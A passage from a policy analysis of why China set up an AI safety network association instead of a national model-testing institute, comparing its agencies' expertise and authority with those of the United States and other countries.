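The Chinese association is also unusual in having no mandate to test models. The French institute has "evaluation" in its name, and its members include the national laboratory that tests products. Canada's institute has federal money for research on the risks of advanced AI. India's is the most similar to China's association, since it mostly distributes research projects to universities, but India has a smaller frontier industry to test. China has Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, and at least three organisations able to test their models, so the lack of a testing role is more surprising there than in India.

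Given this comparison, rival institutions and split ministries aren't needed to explain why China chose a network, but they may still be needed to explain why no ministry will claim it and why it leaves its members' best skills unused.

### Expertise without authority

A June 2026 Asia Society analysis identifies an "expertise-authority gap" in both China and the United States. The people who know how to test frontier models have little power, and the agencies with power lack these specialists.

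In the United States, the renamed safety institute has the most expertise in evaluation and has agreements with the leading companies, but it cannot stop a release. The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office have much more influence, but they mainly work on intelligence and network defence. An executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary classified tests of models' hacking abilities, for which developers may give the government up to 30 days of access before release. The nuclear security agency in the Energy Department comes closest to combining evaluation expertise with influence, because it has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since 2024.

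In China, the expertise is at CAICT and the Shanghai laboratory, which may be able to assess a model but cannot decide what counts as a threat to national security. They also don't appear to have the links with the police and biosecurity experts that would let them test models under classified conditions. The CAC and the security ministries hold the power. The association has expertise but not power, and it has less expertise of its own than its members do.

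The gap can't be what stopped China from founding an institute, because the United States has the same gap and founded one anyway. The American institute did not close the gap, but when it opened, no part of the government routinely saw frontier models before release, so even a tester without authority was a gain. China already had a regulator with that access, so another tester without authority would have added less. A tester with authority would have had to get it from the CAC.

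### Has China named an evaluator since?

As far as is known, China had not named a national evaluator of frontier AI by early December 2026. Several developments since 2025 could be read as steps towards naming one.

At the Politburo's study session in April 2025, Xi told it to improve the "systems and mechanisms for AI regulation". The state security minister was still quoting that phrase in September 2026, in an article translated in Cowhig's *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026). Zheng Nanning, the expert who briefed the April session, warned three months after it that AI systems able to improve themselves could escape control, according to Concordia AI. We don't know whether he told the Politburo the same thing.

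Xi used the words "loss of control" about AI in his Shanghai speech of July 2026. DigiChina's *Forum* called this his first known mention of the risk for AI specifically, but doubted that it showed concern about AI systems with aims of their own. Chinese leaders have long spoken of "controllable" AI, by which they may mean political control or independence from foreign technology.

Chen Yixin, the state security minister, made the most concrete proposal. He called for a system to prevent and control AI risks, with stronger security reviews, new laws and a supervision platform to monitor risks and give early warning, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). He also wanted closer coordination among departments, which suggests he too saw divided authority as a problem.

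Chen was worried about political rumours, spying and foreign hacking tools, and Reuters reported that he named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as dangers to Chinese infrastructure. If his ministry got its monitoring platform, China would have another powerful agency with a stake in AI safety but still no obvious place to test new models from companies like DeepSeek, because monitoring is different from testing models in a laboratory.

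Some Chinese scholars think the existing agencies leave a gap. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University have proposed a permanent centre to assess the risks of open-source AI, run jointly by industry, safety experts and regulators. A foreign ministry official said in August 2026 that China was speeding up research on broader AI legislation. A general AI law would be a natural place to name an evaluator.

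### How well domestic institutions explain the four facts

| Fact | What the domestic explanation offers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No new government agency | Existing bodies did much of the work, and the regulator already had access to models | 1 |
| A counterpart body all the same | Nothing: satisfied agencies had no need of one | 0 |
| A launch only in February 2025 | Explains a long negotiation, but not the choice of Paris | ½ |
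| An outward-facing network without testing | Testing already had owners, and speaking to foreign institutes did not | 1 |
| Total | | 2½ out of 4 |

The full point for the fourth fact is the most debatable score. The association took up the one job in the map that no Chinese body had a national mandate to do, which fits the explanation that it was given whatever work remained. But someone who thinks dangerous-capability testing was also unclaimed could fairly deduct half a point, because the association didn't take that up. The first score could also be lower, since existing bodies covered an institute's work much better on paper than in practice.

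If Chinese agencies had been content with their existing arrangements and nobody abroad had founded an AI safety institute, the agencies would have had no reason to create one.

### If one ministry had been in charge

Suppose that China's leadership, when it created the National Data Administration in the 2023 reorganisation, had also given one ministry clear authority over the safety of advanced AI. Asia Society reports that Xi has balanced his senior officials' portfolios instead of putting AI under one chain of command. Even this seemingly small change would have required him to depart from that habit, and a leader willing to do so might have acted differently on AI in other ways.

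The result would have depended on which ministry was in charge. For the industry ministry, the easy choice was CAICT, which had testers, industry contacts and some experience abroad. It could have become the national institute by changing its title, as Singapore's Digital Trust Centre did, and probably before the Paris summit. The CAC would more likely have expanded its own approval process. Foreign institutes would then have had a counterpart whose main work is censorship, which is why Elmgren and Guest advised against working with the CAC. The planning commission had no model testers and would have had to borrow them from other ministries' institutions. That arrangement might have looked a lot like the association, but with a published mandate.

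In the first two cases, China would probably have had an official evaluator by February 2025, and the association might never have existed. A completely new agency seems unlikely in any of the cases, because each ministry could have used people already in place. Split authority therefore explains the association's weakness better than it explains why China founded no new agency. The better explanation for the missing agency is that China already had CAICT, the Shanghai laboratory and a regulator that could demand to see the models.
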